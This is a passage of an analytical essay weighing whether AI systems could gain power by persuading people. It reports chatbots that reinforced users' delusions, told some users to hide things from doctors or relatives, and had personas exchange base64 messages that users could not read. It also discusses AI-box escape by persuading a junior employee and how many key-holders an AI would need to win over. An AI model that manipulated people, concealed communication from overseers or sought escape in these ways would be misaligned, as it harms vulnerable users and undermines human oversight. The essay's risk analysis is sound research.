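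Much of what users did failed at its supposed purpose. Brooks's warnings to governments got one reply, and Gavalas looked for a truck and found none. Lopez calls the personas' plans for a new civilization "very silly". The killings are the exception, but killing a relative at home takes no coordination, and it is still unknown what ChatGPT contributed to the planned attack at Tumbler Ridge.

**Secrecy.** Some chatbots told users to hide things from doctors or relatives. But ChatGPT also told Torres to contact the press and Brooks to alert the police, and all of these conversations left logs. The most elaborate attempt at secrecy that Lopez found was a conversation between two personas in base64, a standard encoding that any programmer can reverse. The users passing the messages along presumably couldn't read them, but Lopez decoded them and published some.

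**Gains that accumulate.** A user who dies, goes to prison or enters a hospital can no longer advance anyone's plan. The seeds and spores could in principle build on one another, and Lopez expects the personas to survive on models that anyone can download. But Lopez also saw the whole phenomenon weaken noticeably in August 2025, in large part because of one product decision, OpenAI's first removal of GPT-4o.

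### Weak systems as a lower bound

People who accept the any-output argument have a good reply. Nobody built GPT-4o or Replika to gain power, and neither seems to have tried. If systems that weak could accidentally lead people to kill and die, a far more capable one that was trying to gain power should be able to do more. The failures then show only what happens when no system is trying, and the cases give a minimum for what text can do, leaving open how much more a capable system could achieve.

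Part of this is simply true. For any act, let $P_s(i)$ be the highest probability with which system $s$ could get person $i$ to do it, using any text it can write. A more capable system can write everything a weaker one can and choose better among the possibilities, so given the same access to that person,

$$P_{\text{capable}}(i) \ge P_{\text{weak}}(i)$$

But the inequality applies to each person separately. Gavalas's trips to Miami show that some text could get him to go there, but not that text could have any such effect on his father, a bank manager or an engineer with the keys to a data center.

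The cases also don't show the upper limit of what text can do. *Levels of superpersuasion* argues that intelligence cannot always make up for a narrow channel of communication. A brilliant chess program restricted to half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and a system limited to 500 words might be in a similar position. The essay ranks persuasion from below human level up to complete control of another person's behavior. It says it would be surprising if AI exceeded the persuasiveness of history's most charismatic leaders, applied to huge numbers of people at once with a message tailored to each.

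That is a very high upper limit for a skeptic to accept. A system that could reach it would be powerful by any standard. It would need access to all those people, which an isolated system would lack but ChatGPT already has.

The same essay gives little weight to Yudkowsky's trials, because the gatekeepers knew they were writing to Yudkowsky and not guarding a dangerous machine. It adds that prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. Defenders of the trials reply that the results are another lower bound, because the AI player had only human intelligence and still sometimes won. But the gatekeepers stood to lose only some pride and a little money ($10 in the first trial and $20 in the second), so the wins are weak evidence of what guards would do if they believed that lives depended on saying no.

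### Rare responders and people with keys

The most direct answer to the lower-bound reply is that finding a few responsive people among hundreds of millions is very different from persuading a specific person. Suppose, for illustration, that a system could get one person in 5,000 to do something drastic on its behalf. It would find many helpers among ChatGPT's users, but its chance of persuading the only person who holds a key it needs would be 0.02%. If it needed three particular people, and their decisions were independent, its chance of persuading all three would be one in 125 billion.

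This answer weakens when many people hold a key. If any one of 2,000 employees could do what the system needs, the chance that at least one would agree is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{5{,}000}\right)^{2{,}000} \approx 33\%$$

A company that relied on such people being rare would be taking a serious risk. But the calculation overstates the system's power, because it counts every drastic act as useful to the system. Most of the people in the known cases did something that suited their own fears or hopes. Getting an employee to copy the right file on the right day is a much more specific goal, and the rate for that could be far lower than one in 5,000.

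Research on human persuasion also suggests that such acts are hard to produce on demand. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* finds that most one-off techniques have small effects. Flattery reliably makes people like the flatterer, but it much less reliably gets them to do what the flatterer wants. According to the review, long dependence on a chatbot is more dangerous than a single clever conversation. This fits the cases, in which the most elaborate beliefs took weeks to build. The petition trials fit the review less well, since a few minutes of conversation were enough to get people to act, though only to sign a petition.

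A second answer is that the people chatbots influence most easily seldom hold much power. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, considered this in a report on whether anyone could use chatbot-induced psychosis as a weapon. *Manipulating minds*, by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, summarizes the report. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, the researchers think near-term cases are unlikely to affect key security roles, and they worry more about deliberate targeting and about future systems that could influence high-risk people.

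This answer has two problems. First, powerful people can be vulnerable too. *Levels of superpersuasion* gives the example of Rasputin, the faith healer who gained great influence over the last Russian tsar and his wife, largely because they believed he could heal their sick son. Second, a system might not need to persuade a powerful person. Yudkowsky says that under lax security a real AI could escape by persuading "a night janitor with a cellphone". Whether a system could gain power through vulnerable people therefore depends on what an organization lets its most junior staff do alone.

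Rasputin's story also illustrates the third answer, that other people notice. Nobles he had not won over saw what was happening and murdered him. Relatives noticed in several of the chatbot cases, and the companies' own software flagged several too. But noticing often wasn't enough. Wongbandue's wife could not keep him at home, and OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account without calling the police. The known cases are also the ones that somebody noticed, so they can't show how many others went undetected. A capable system would presumably be harder to detect, because it would ask for something that looked like ordinary work rather than a truck ambush.

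A second opinion may protect people best. *Reviewing the evidence* cites classic experiments in which people had to judge something simple after hearing a whole group give the wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but only 5% to 10% of the time if one other person dissented. The review found no research on whether friends or relatives can talk someone out of a belief that a chatbot keeps reinforcing. When Brooks's brother tried to do this, ChatGPT helped Brooks answer him.

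Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had to decide alone, since the rules kept their friends out. He suggested a harder version of the test, in which the AI player would have to convince all or most of a committee. If each of three members had a one in ten chance of giving in, and they decided independently, the chance of all three giving in would be one in a thousand. But real committee members talk to one another, so one member might persuade the other two to refuse or to give in.
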